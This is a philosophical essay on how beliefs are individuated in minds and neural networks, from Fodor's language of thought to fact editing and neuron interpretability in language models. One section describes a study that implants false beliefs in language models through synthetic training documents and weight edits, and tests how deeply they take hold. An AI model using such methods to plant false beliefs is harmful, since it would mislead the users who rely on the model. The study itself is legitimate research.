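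Stich supposes that the disease erased her other beliefs but left her reasoning intact, so her mental sentence kept its causal role. If someone had restored the belief that assassinated people are dead, the surviving sentence would have combined with it as before, and she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. A narrow causal account therefore implies, wrongly in most people's judgement, that she still believed McKinley was assassinated.

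A defender of causal roles could reply that the step from ASSASSINATED to DEAD is itself part of the role of ASSASSINATED. Mrs T no longer takes that step, so the role has changed and she has lost the belief. This gives the right answer, but it means that what looked like one of her opinions about assassination now helps determine which symbol she has. People have different opinions about almost everything, so this makes it harder for two people to share a symbol.

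Stich also describes cases in which two people seem to share a belief even though its causal roles differ greatly. Suppose someone tells a sighted person and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a cat in the next room, and both believe it. It seems natural to say that they now believe the same thing, although they could have found out about the cat in vastly different ways. People become less sure when the story makes sight important, which suggests that our judgements about sameness depend partly on what we want to know.

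### The dilemma

All reasoners may share some general rules, such as inferring Y from X and IF X THEN Y. But these rules don't distinguish one symbol from another, because with a suitable conditional they can connect any sentence to any other. A causal-role theorist therefore needs more specific links. In Aydede's examples, people who come to believe that something is a cat tend to believe that it is an animal, and those who come to believe that something is a tiger tend to believe that it is dangerous. But if you tend to infer that a bachelor is neurotic and your neighbour doesn't, BACHELOR has a different role in each of you.

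The dilemma now runs as follows:

1. Psychological laws explain what many people do, so many people must be able to have the beliefs that the laws mention.
2. If we type beliefs by broad content, people can share them, but we can't explain why Oedipus marries Jocasta.
3. If we type them by causal role, we can explain it. But if every link counts, almost any difference of opinion gives two people different symbols, and they share no beliefs.
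4. If only some links count, those links must be lawlike, hold for people in general, and be numerous enough to give each symbol a role of its own.
5. No set of links seems to meet all three conditions.

The view that every link counts is a form of holism. Fodor thinks that anyone who types mental sentences by causal role ends up a holist, because he doubts, following W. V. Quine, that the links that fix a concept can be separated from mere opinions. Aydede complains that Fodor simply assumes Quine was right. Aydede's own argument is better, because it works even if some links, such as the one from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED, do hold by meaning alone. There are too few such links to tell all our concepts apart. If the link to ANIMAL were the only one that counted, for example, CAT and DOG would have the same role. To separate them, we would have to add links that depend on what people happen to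 believe about cats and dogs. Even links that seem obvious may not hold for everyone. We think of stars as celestial objects, but some ancient Greeks apparently took them for holes in the celestial spheres, with fire shining through.

Logical words are a partial exception. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, criticising Schneider's view that every link counts, points out that a few rules are probably enough to identify a logical word. A symbol means *and* if a thinker infers X AND Y from X and Y, and infers each part from X AND Y. Similarly, a chess piece is a knight because of the few moves it can legally make, whatever the player's strategy. Two people can therefore share the symbol AND while disagreeing about everything else. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for PARIS or CAPITAL.

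Stich's own solution was to replace sameness of content with similarity, which comes in degrees and varies with context. On this view, there need not be a moment at which Mrs T lost her belief.

### Does syntax help?

Fodor treats the case of Oedipus like that of François, who has one mental word for Gary and another for Ajar. Oedipus has two mental words for the same woman, and so two concepts of her.

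This works well enough within one person. But if concepts are to be public, other people must be able to have the same mental word as Oedipus, and Aydede asks what would make it the same. Reference can't, because JOCASTA and MOTHER are different words that refer to the same woman. Physical properties probably can't either. That leaves causal role, but Fodor had rejected causal-role theories of content because a word's causal role differs from person to person.

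Aydede concludes that typing symbols "syntactically" across people is the same project as giving them narrow content. Suppose a psychologist wants to state a law that BACHELOR leads to UNMARRIED in everyone. She has to pick out the right symbol in each head without mentioning what it means, so she can use only how the symbols affect one another. Finding a role that people share is equally hard whether she calls it a content or a syntactic type.

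If this is right, Stich's objection to a psychology based on content, that it would leave out people whose beliefs are very different from our own, also applies to his syntactic theory. His syntactic laws need specific links between symbols, and these will hold only among people with fairly similar beliefs. Dividing content into reference and causal role does not help, since people would still need to share the causal role.

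Fodor suggested a test for when two symbols that a machine reads from a tape are of the same type. They are if the machine would always end up in the same state whichever one it received. Aydede accepts that this makes sense for a single machine. To apply the test across two machines, we would have to ask whether both treat the symbols alike in every context, and they will do so only if they run the same program, perhaps with the same stored information. So the test works across machines only if they already share most of the likeness it was supposed to establish.

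Piccinini's *On Individuating LOT Symbols* proposes a less demanding test, which identifies a symbol by how it affects the basic components of the computing system. People with the same basic architecture could then share symbols despite their different beliefs. Schneider replied by asking what such a role would be in a brain. The test also may not distinguish PARIS from LYON, since the same components might handle both names in the same way.

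### Sharing beliefs without sharing symbols

Schneider accepts that every link counts, and tries to show that psychological explanation can still work. She types a symbol by its role in the algorithms of the brain's central system, which brings together information from different sources (Schneider and Katz 2011, *Rethinking the language of thought*). One of her arguments is that any coarser typing would leave psychological explanations incomplete or their laws open to counterexamples. People may then share few symbols, if any, but they can still share broad contents, and many psychological laws require only that. For example, the moon looks larger near the horizon to people with all sorts of beliefs about it.

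On this approach, Oedipus is an exception to a law about broad content. To explain why, Schneider needs only to compare Oedipus's symbols with each other. Oedipus has two symbols for the same woman and has not linked them, but his success depends on doing so. Anyone in that position will seem to act irrationally, whatever symbols other people have.

The *Notre Dame* reviewer objects that if sameness requires the same total role, even one person's symbol doesn't stay the same over time. Oedipus learns new things about Jocasta every day, so the total role of his symbol JOCASTA keeps changing, but he still has to remember that she is his wife. Rupert suggests tracing the symbol's history instead. A group of neurons can gradually lose some members and gain others and remain the same symbol, so long as each stage develops from the one before in an orderly way. This is a plausible answer for one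 person, but it replaces total role with causal history, and it doesn't extend to Ada and Bruno, because his symbols did not develop from hers.

Treating Frege cases as exceptions is also controversial. Fodor (1994) argued for it partly on the grounds that people usually know that two of their symbols refer to the same thing when this matters to what they are doing. Aydede and Robbins reject his argument in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* (2001). The *Notre Dame* reviewer doubts that the cases are rare, since mathematics is full of equations that took great effort to discover. Someone can also notice that a triangle has equal sides without noticing that it has equal angles, even if she knows that the two always occur together.

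Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, offer a defence that doesn't depend on rarity. Fred wants his neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to like him. He hears that Clemens is vain and writes him a flattering letter. If he had heard instead that Mark Twain was vain, without knowing that Twain was Clemens, he would not have written. Almotahari and Gray argue that the law explaining the letter should not mention the symbols Fred used, for the same reason that a law of physics should not say that pennies conduct electricity. Pennies do, but only because they are made of metal. Similarly, Fred would still have written the letter if he had thought of his neighbour as Twain in both his belief and his desire, so the choice of symbol was irrelevant. In their view, Fred's failure to write when he hears about Twain does not refute the law, just as an albino raven does not refute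 the claim that ravens are black.

The argument gives a good reason to leave particular symbols out of psychological laws. It gives less reason to leave out the requirement that Fred's belief and desire use the *same* symbol, because he doesn't write when they use different ones. A law could include that requirement without threatening publicity. It would apply to both Fred and Ada if each one's own belief and desire shared a symbol, even if none of Fred's symbols matched any of Ada's.

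Rupert uses a similar idea to answer an objection from Aydede. Suppose that Superman is real and that a villain attacks a crowd while Superman stands nearby disguised as Clark Kent, wearing glasses. Many people run away instead of asking him for help. They seem to share a CLARK KENT symbol that differs from their SUPERMAN symbol. Rupert says they need to share only a contrast between two symbols. Each person has two symbols for the man but doesn't treat them as referring to the same person. The active symbol is connected to states that mean *mild-mannered* or *wears spectacles*, and the other to states that mean *powerful*. People can share these states by broad content, so one law can explain why they all run.

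Fodor asked Rupert whether this brought back holism, since no two people have the same network of connections. Rupert replied that they need to share only the beliefs that made them run. This seems right when the aim is to explain behaviour. Fifty passengers can board the 8:04 for the same reason even if each has a different symbol for Paris.

But some words have no referent for people to share. The *Notre Dame* reviewer gives "ghost" and "soul" as likely examples. People who believe there is a ghost in the attic tend to stay out of the attic, and they behave differently if they believe there is a unicorn in the garden. If neither "ghost" nor "unicorn" refers to anything, reference can't distinguish the two words. Rupert could describe GHOST by its connections to words that do refer, such as DEAD, and count only the connections that keep people out of the attic. That might explain why two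 people both avoid the attic, but it would not settle whether they have the same belief about what is in it.

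## Can one belief act as a separate cause when a network stores everything together?

The dispute about how to sort mental sentences assumes that a head contains separate sentences. If so, Ada's belief about the 8:04 and her belief about the price of bread are separate items, and the first can send her to the station while the second does nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store information without separate items of this kind. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

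### What common sense expects of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues attribute to common sense the view that beliefs are semantically interpretable (each is a belief that something is the case), functionally discrete and causally active. They call this view propositional modularity.

Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know what keys and refrigerators are to have this belief, but given that background, it seems he can gain or lose it by itself. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts the general idea but thinks "one at a time" is an exaggeration. In her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, so he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone.

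Causal activity is a more demanding requirement. Inspector Clouseau has heard that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used. He may have believed for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in this inference. Fodor's belief box easily allows for this, since a process can use the sentence about the train without using the one about the hotel.

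### Seventeen sentences about animals

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show how a memory could lack these features. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It received sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as strings of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has. Ten of its sixteen training sentences were true and six, such as "Fish have fleas", were false. The researchers trained it by backpropagation, a standard method that works backwards from errors in the output to adjust each weight, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

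If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, Network A has only 68 weights to hold all this. Many of them contribute both to the answer about dogs and fur and to other answers. No single unit or weight stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of that proposition played a causal role in a particular answer.

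They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, one could point to the part that encodes the extra sentence. But the weights of Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference amounted to the belief that fish have eggs.

The comparison also bears on whether two systems can share a belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others with slightly different training sets. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe, except that they all give the right answer. In common-sense psychology, however, people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine kind, and there can be psychological laws about them. Ramsey and colleagues credit this version of the argument to Fodor, who would have welcomed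 it as a reason to doubt that minds are networks of this sort.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs do not exist applies only if human memory is widely distributed, its individual hidden units have no natural interpretation, and the network is itself the correct psychological theory. A network that merely implemented Fodor's belief box would be compatible with the existence of beliefs. Even a radically new theory can keep the things the old one described. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, but he still held that planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would instead be rejected like phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), but they admit that such verdicts are judgement calls.

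Network A seems a poor place to look for beliefs. Each sentence has one input and one output, and the network never uses one sentence to infer another, so Clouseau's situation can't arise in it. A state whose only effect is to produce "true" in response to one string has hardly any causal role, however neatly the network stores it. The comparison with Network B is also a problem, because Ramsey and colleagues trained the two networks separately, and separate training runs can produce different weights even from the same sentences. Some of the differences may therefore have had nothing to do with the extra sentence about fish eggs. Teaching Network A that sentence and seeing what changed would have been more informative.

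### Looking above the weights

The discrete states might be in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and other sentences have their own points. The belief that dogs have fur might be this point.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activations. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they haven't thought about it today. A network has only one overall pattern of activation at a time, so it can't hold thousands of lasting beliefs in that form.

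A stored belief might instead be a lasting disposition to produce the right pattern, just as a dry sugar lump is disposed to dissolve in water. But Ramsey and colleagues object that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle. Clouseau's disposition to say that the hotel is closed doesn't help explain whether he used that information to catch the butler in a lie.

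This is a fair objection to treating dispositions as complete beliefs, but it is a problem for Fodor too. Egan points out that nobody has enough mental sentences for everything they believe. Defenders of mentalese therefore also treat many stored beliefs as dispositions, and they haven't explained how such a belief comes to play a part in reasoning. She sees no reason why stored and active beliefs need the same account, since a network's weights could explain the stored ones and its activations the active ones.

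Andy Clark replied to the argument about kinds by looking for similarities at a higher level than individual weights. Cluster analysis groups a network's activation vectors by how close together they lie. In a network that Jeff Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence, words with similar uses produced nearby vectors. Two networks with different weights might still group their inputs in similar ways. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, defends Clark's objection against a reply by Stich and Ted Warfield, but still sides with the eliminativists because of doubts about causal efficacy. This worry is reasonable, because a cluster might be a useful summary for the researcher without affecting what happens inside the network. Testing this would require moving an activation vector from one cluster to another and checking whether the network's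 behaviour changed accordingly.

### Does common sense care how memory works?

Egan restates the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles.
4. So, if the best models of human thought are networks like this, common sense is wrong.

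The second step follows from the first only if we also assume that a cause must be a discrete part. The pressure of a gas can burst a balloon even though no part of the gas is the pressure. Egan's own example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure underneath has no distinct role in biochemistry. Biochemists had in fact found the exact mutation long before, but the general point doesn't depend on this example. She also cites a small distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one could add or delete a single representation.

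Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that eliminativists face a dilemma. If common sense requires only that something in the brain implements beliefs, then finding that the brain is a network can't refute it. If common sense requires a particular architecture, such as symbols that combine into sentences, then eliminativists need to show that ordinary people are committed to this, and Bogdan finds their evidence inadequate. Introspection doesn't help them either. His own spontaneous thoughts seem to him a loose flow of half-formed associations, and if this were evidence about architecture, it would strongly favor networks.

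Bogdan is probably right that common sense includes no theory of mental wiring. But in everyday explanations, it does seem to matter which of two beliefs produced an action. If a manager believes both that an employee stole from the till and that he has joined a union, a tribunal may need to know which belief led her to dismiss him. This requires something between Bogdan's two options. The beliefs needn't be in different places, but acting on one must differ in some way from acting on the other. In a network, one could look for that difference by disabling one piece of information at a time.

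### One cause behind several abilities

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system can have "tacit knowledge" of a rule without storing an explicit statement of it, provided a single internal cause lies behind a whole family of responses. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this idea to language models, using a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have learned each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, or all those sentences might engage one mechanism, a "causal common factor", which leads to "Paris". Networks of either kind could give identical answers, but interfering with them would reveal the difference. Changing the shared mechanism should alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one memorised sentence should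 alter only that answer.

Davies thought that distributed networks could not meet this standard. He required every input about a given thing to share some property that triggers the common mechanism, as every copy of a mentalese word would. But a distributed network may represent coffee differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding requires only that the representations be close enough together for the network to process them in the same way. This change is sensible because Davies introduced the shared property to explain how similar inputs come to have a common cause, and neighbouring vectors might do that just as well.

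Tacit knowledge is not enough for belief, because a belief can be used for almost any purpose. A speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule that she uses only when forming sentences. Similarly, if a mechanism produces the answer to every paraphrase of "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" but has no effect when the model plans a walking tour, it plays little of the causal role of a belief.

### Editing a single fact

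Budding's main evidence comes from ROME, a fact-editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first corrupted a model's activations until it no longer said that the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain blocks of units in the model's middle layers. They then changed the weights of one such block so that it would associate the tower with Rome. According to Budding, such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. They could also affect related answers. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model said that a person walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

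In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the locations identified by tracing. So although editing looks like the experiment that Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible, a successful edit shows only that researchers can redirect a model's answers about one fact. They may not have found the state that originally carried the fact, and there may be more than one. The later finding that models rely on different weights for the same fact in different tasks also makes a single common cause less likely.

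A successful edit should change whatever depends on the edited fact and nothing else. Common sense expects the same when a person acquires a new belief. Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome should cancel her plan to see it from the Seine, but she should not conclude that the Louvre has moved too. Testing an edit only with paraphrases of the fact is not enough, because the network could pass by acquiring a new verbal habit rather than a new belief.

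### How deep does an implanted fact go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested implanted facts much more severely. They implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about slightly earlier events, or were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible were blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

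They compared three ways of implanting each claim:

- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *Direct editing.* AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, changed particular weights to encode a series of short statements that together made up the claim.
- *Further training.* The model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim to be true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

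One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F. To see how far it spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Baking temperature affects all of these tasks, though none is a direct question about it. The researchers also challenged the claim by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a passage that agreed with the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

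AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompting did much better on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Further training worked best. Except for the blatant falsehoods, the claims usually influenced the models' responses on the indirect tasks and survived the challenges. Some models tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test with six claims in the model Qwen3-32B, Slocum and colleagues found almost no relation between how long the model reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and whether it kept the false claim.

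Inside the model, a standard truth probe tended to classify claims as true whether they came from prompting or from further training. Since the model often dropped the prompted claims in debate, passing this test can't be enough for belief. The researchers therefore devised a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate false from true claims on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers note that the model may still believe a claim that a probe picks out as false, because the probe could be responding to some oddity of the synthetic documents.

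These results are good evidence that a network can acquire something close to a particular false belief, with many of the appropriate effects, but weaker evidence that the belief is discrete. Each "fact" was a short story about a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences. The researchers used stories partly because a bare claim leaves too much open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Without the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model also brought up the implanted claim too readily in answer to unrelated questions. Henry, by contrast, can learn where the keys are by being told once, without then bringing them up in unrelated conversations.

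The training method allows a comparison that Ramsey and colleagues could not make with Networks A and B. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns an adjustment to add to them, so subtracting the adjustment would restore the old model exactly. In that sense the new belief can be removed, even if the adjustment affects weights all over the network. But the adjustment also contains whatever else the model learned from 80,000 documents. If one adjustment contains forty implanted claims, subtracting it removes all forty, so the original problem of separating them remains.

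The implanted claims did not always behave like single beliefs either. A model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Different mechanisms may have handled the two tasks, or one stored claim may have competed with older knowledge, which the request for criticism favoured. People are inconsistent too. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry might believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to disable whatever supports the physics answers and see whether the model also stopped treating the law as true elsewhere.

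Later work tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the firmness of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt each time. Facts stated this way influenced the trained model more than the original model. Under repeated challenge, however, the trained model gave them up more easily than 25 other models gave up facts implanted by training alone, using 10,000 documents about a single fact for each model. If holding firm under challenge is part of the role of a stored belief, it still seems to matter whether the information is in the weights or only in the prompt.

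### Neurons with one main job

Ramsey and colleagues assumed that the individual hidden units of a distributed network have no recognisable meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this is mostly false of modern networks. The blogger thezvi quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

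Cammarata thinks researchers often mistook an unfamiliar concept for a jumble of familiar ones. An early image model had a neuron that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years this was a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his new explanation that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Other neurons seem to have gained meanings by association. One responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

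That last example shows why the 90% figure should be treated with caution. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that with enough ingenuity one can find a common theme in almost any list. Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools probably explain part of the rise, but thezvi cautions against comparing the old and new figures directly.

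*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. It found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the features researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, a tool meant to separate mixed concepts. It also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This is much closer to Clouseau's inference than anything in Network A, because researchers can alter one step and observe the effect on the conclusion.

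If these findings hold up, they undermine the 1990 argument as applied to language models, because that argument covers only networks whose hidden units have no natural interpretation. They don't show that the models have discrete beliefs. A neuron for Paris, like a person's concept of Paris, may be active whatever attitude the model takes to a claim about the city. It may also help the model recall everything it has stored about Paris, in which case disabling the neuron would remove many beliefs at once. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a similar worry. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and knowing what the neuron represents would not reveal this.

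A belief might be a connection between two such neurons. Ramsey and colleagues allowed that in some simple networks, a strong link from a unit for dogs to a unit for fur might represent the proposition that dogs have fur. But such a link can't easily distinguish "dogs have fur" from "dogs shed fur", or from a mere tendency to think of fur when dogs come up. A list of active neurons also can't settle what a model believes about two cities, because the true belief that Paris is north of Lyon and the false belief that Lyon is north of Paris involve the same concepts.

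## Does a belief need sentence-like parts?

English uses word order to distinguish the claim that Paris is north of Lyon from the claim that Lyon is north of Paris. Jerry Fodor thought minds do something similar, and in 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that no network without sentence-like representations could be a good model of the mind.

### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, whether or not she believes either. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, call this systematicity. They contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Neither native speakers nor thinkers have gaps like this.

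Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of most animals. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it should be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit this is an empirical bet and allow for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to a predator's shape as an unanalysed whole.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ability to think that Jerry loves Paul comes with the ability to think that Paul loves Jerry.
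2. The best explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts in different arrangements, as the two English sentences do.
3. If a network's representations have no such parts, it could have a state for one thought and none for the other, so it doesn't explain systematicity.
4. If a network's representations do have such parts, and its processes respond to their arrangement, it is only a way of implementing mentalese.

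The third step depends on a contrast between two simple machines. One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears it writes "A". The string "A&B" contains an "A", and the machine's rule uses this. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label contains an "A", and the network would run the same way with different labels. Spreading the node over a hundred units wouldn't help, because a fragment of the pattern need not mean anything by itself. Separate features for Jerry-as-lover and Jerry-as-beloved wouldn't help either, because if they are unrelated, a network could have the first without the second.

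Inference also seems to need recurring parts. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same in both premises. Smolensky suggested that a symbol's meaning might vary from context to context, with only a family resemblance between the variants. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that nobody has said what kind of resemblance would keep the inference valid.

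The second step explains systematicity only with the added assumption that the same words can go before and after LOVES. Without it, a mentalese could have a grammar in which JERRY may come before LOVES but never after it. Someone who thought in that language could think that Jerry loves Mary but not that Mary loves Jerry, which is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say nobody has. The assumption is reasonable, but a defender of networks can make a similar one.

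McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the argument as a dilemma: connectionism (the view that the mind is a network of this kind) either fails to explain systematicity or fails to offer an alternative to mentalese. In the second case, networks would not replace Fodor's theory, but they would contain mental sentences, which would help anyone looking for beliefs in them.

### How to bind a name to a role

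Smolensky (1990) replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by showing how a network could combine Jerry, Paul and love in a single vector that still represents who loves whom. The method divides a structure into roles and fillers. In "Jerry loves Paul", Jerry fills the role of lover and Paul fills the role of beloved. Each filler and each role has its own vector.

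Suppose the vectors are:

- Jerry = (1, 2) and Paul = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8) and beloved = (0.8, −0.6)

(The verb would need a third role, and so longer role vectors. It is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

Simply adding the two names gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky instead binds each filler to its role with an outer product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. He then adds the results:

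```
Jerry ⊗ lover  +  Paul ⊗ beloved  =  Jerry loves Paul

[0.6  0.8]        [2.4  -1.8]        [3.0  -1.0]
[1.2  1.6]   +    [0.8  -0.6]   =    [2.0   1.0]

Paul ⊗ lover   +  Jerry ⊗ beloved =  Paul loves Jerry

[1.8  2.4]        [0.8  -0.6]        [2.6   1.8]
[0.6  0.8]   +    [1.6  -1.2]   =    [2.2  -0.4]
```

Reading row by row gives the vector (3, −1, 2, 1) for the first sentence and (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) for the second. The vectors differ even though they are built from the same parts.

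To find out who the lover is in the first sentence, multiply each row by the lover vector and add:

- first row: 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1
- second row: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is Jerry. Multiplying by the beloved vector gives (3, 1), which is Paul. Because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying by the lover vector keeps that role's filler and cancels the other. If the role vectors were not at right angles, the network could still recover the fillers by multiplying by a different set of vectors, as long as no role vector was a weighted sum of the others.

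When a network stores several sentences by adding their matrices, the total can fail to show which names belong to the same sentence. The total for "Jerry loves Paul" and "Ada loves Bruno" is exactly the same as the total for "Jerry loves Bruno" and "Ada loves Paul", because both contain the same two lovers and the same two beloveds. Smolensky notes the same problem with strings of letters. One remedy is to use the method again and bind each whole sentence to a further role, such as *first belief* or *second belief*. The representation then grows with every level. In this example, one sentence takes four numbers and two sentences kept separate take eight.

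### Can a part be a cause if it isn't there?

The numbers for "Jerry loves Paul" are 3, −1, 2 and 1. Jerry's vector, (1, 2), isn't written in any one place among them. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, thought that this was fatal. According to Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), they required that a genuine part be present as a token whenever the whole is. The word "Jerry" passes this test, since nobody can write "Jerry loves Paul" without writing "Jerry". Smolensky's Jerry fails it, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything. They also accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. (The phrase "a nine-word sentence" represents something with nine words, but has only three itself.)

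The worked example suggests that they were too quick. Suppose the relation is marriage instead of love. If Jerry is married to Paul, then Paul is married to Jerry, and a network can draw this conclusion in one step by multiplying the first matrix by a fixed one:

```
[3.0  -1.0]     [0.96   0.28]     [2.6   1.8]
[2.0   1.0]  ×  [0.28  -0.96]  =  [2.2  -0.4]
```

The same matrix swaps the partners in the representation of any marriage, including marriages the network has never represented before, without recovering either name along the way. So the process depends on the structure of the representation, although the parts are never present separately. If Ada had filled the first role instead of Jerry, the result would have had Ada in the second role. That seems to be enough for the filler of the first role to make a causal difference.

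A better objection is that the same four numbers can be divided up in other ways. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first matrix would consist of a filler (3, 2) in one role and a filler (−1, 1) in the other, and neither is Jerry or Paul. The arithmetic alone doesn't favour any one division. The rest of the network could favour the division into Jerry and Paul, if later steps multiply by *lover* and *beloved* and not by some other pair of vectors. So to show that Jerry is a part of a network's state, a researcher has to show how the network uses that state, not just find a formula that extracts him.

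Aydede, by contrast, argues that a system has a language of thought if its representations combine so that different expressions have different forms and their parts can be recovered, and if its processes are sensitive to how the representations combine. In his view the physical method of combination doesn't matter, because a system of logic is abstract and people can write it in many notations. Placing symbols side by side is only one method. In 1997 he thought it was still unknown whether networks could meet the second condition without explicit parts. If they could, he says, they would be new and possibly very exciting examples of a language of thought rather than rivals to it.

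Smolensky wanted more than a network that implements a symbolic program, which he thought might be faster and survive more damage but would be just as brittle. In his view, the network should process a sentence by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that strict rules describe its behaviour only approximately. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini also uses tensor products to argue that a network can be systematic without implementing a classical architecture. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, calls this middle position a "Nonclassical" language of thought. He argues that what we know about neurons rules out Fodor's version, in which the brain works like a digital computer. But he thinks some human thought uses a language whose parts act as subjects and predicates without being digital symbols.

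To identify beliefs in such a system, it matters whether changing the filler of one role changes everything that should depend on it and nothing else. Whether we call the system mentalese makes little difference.

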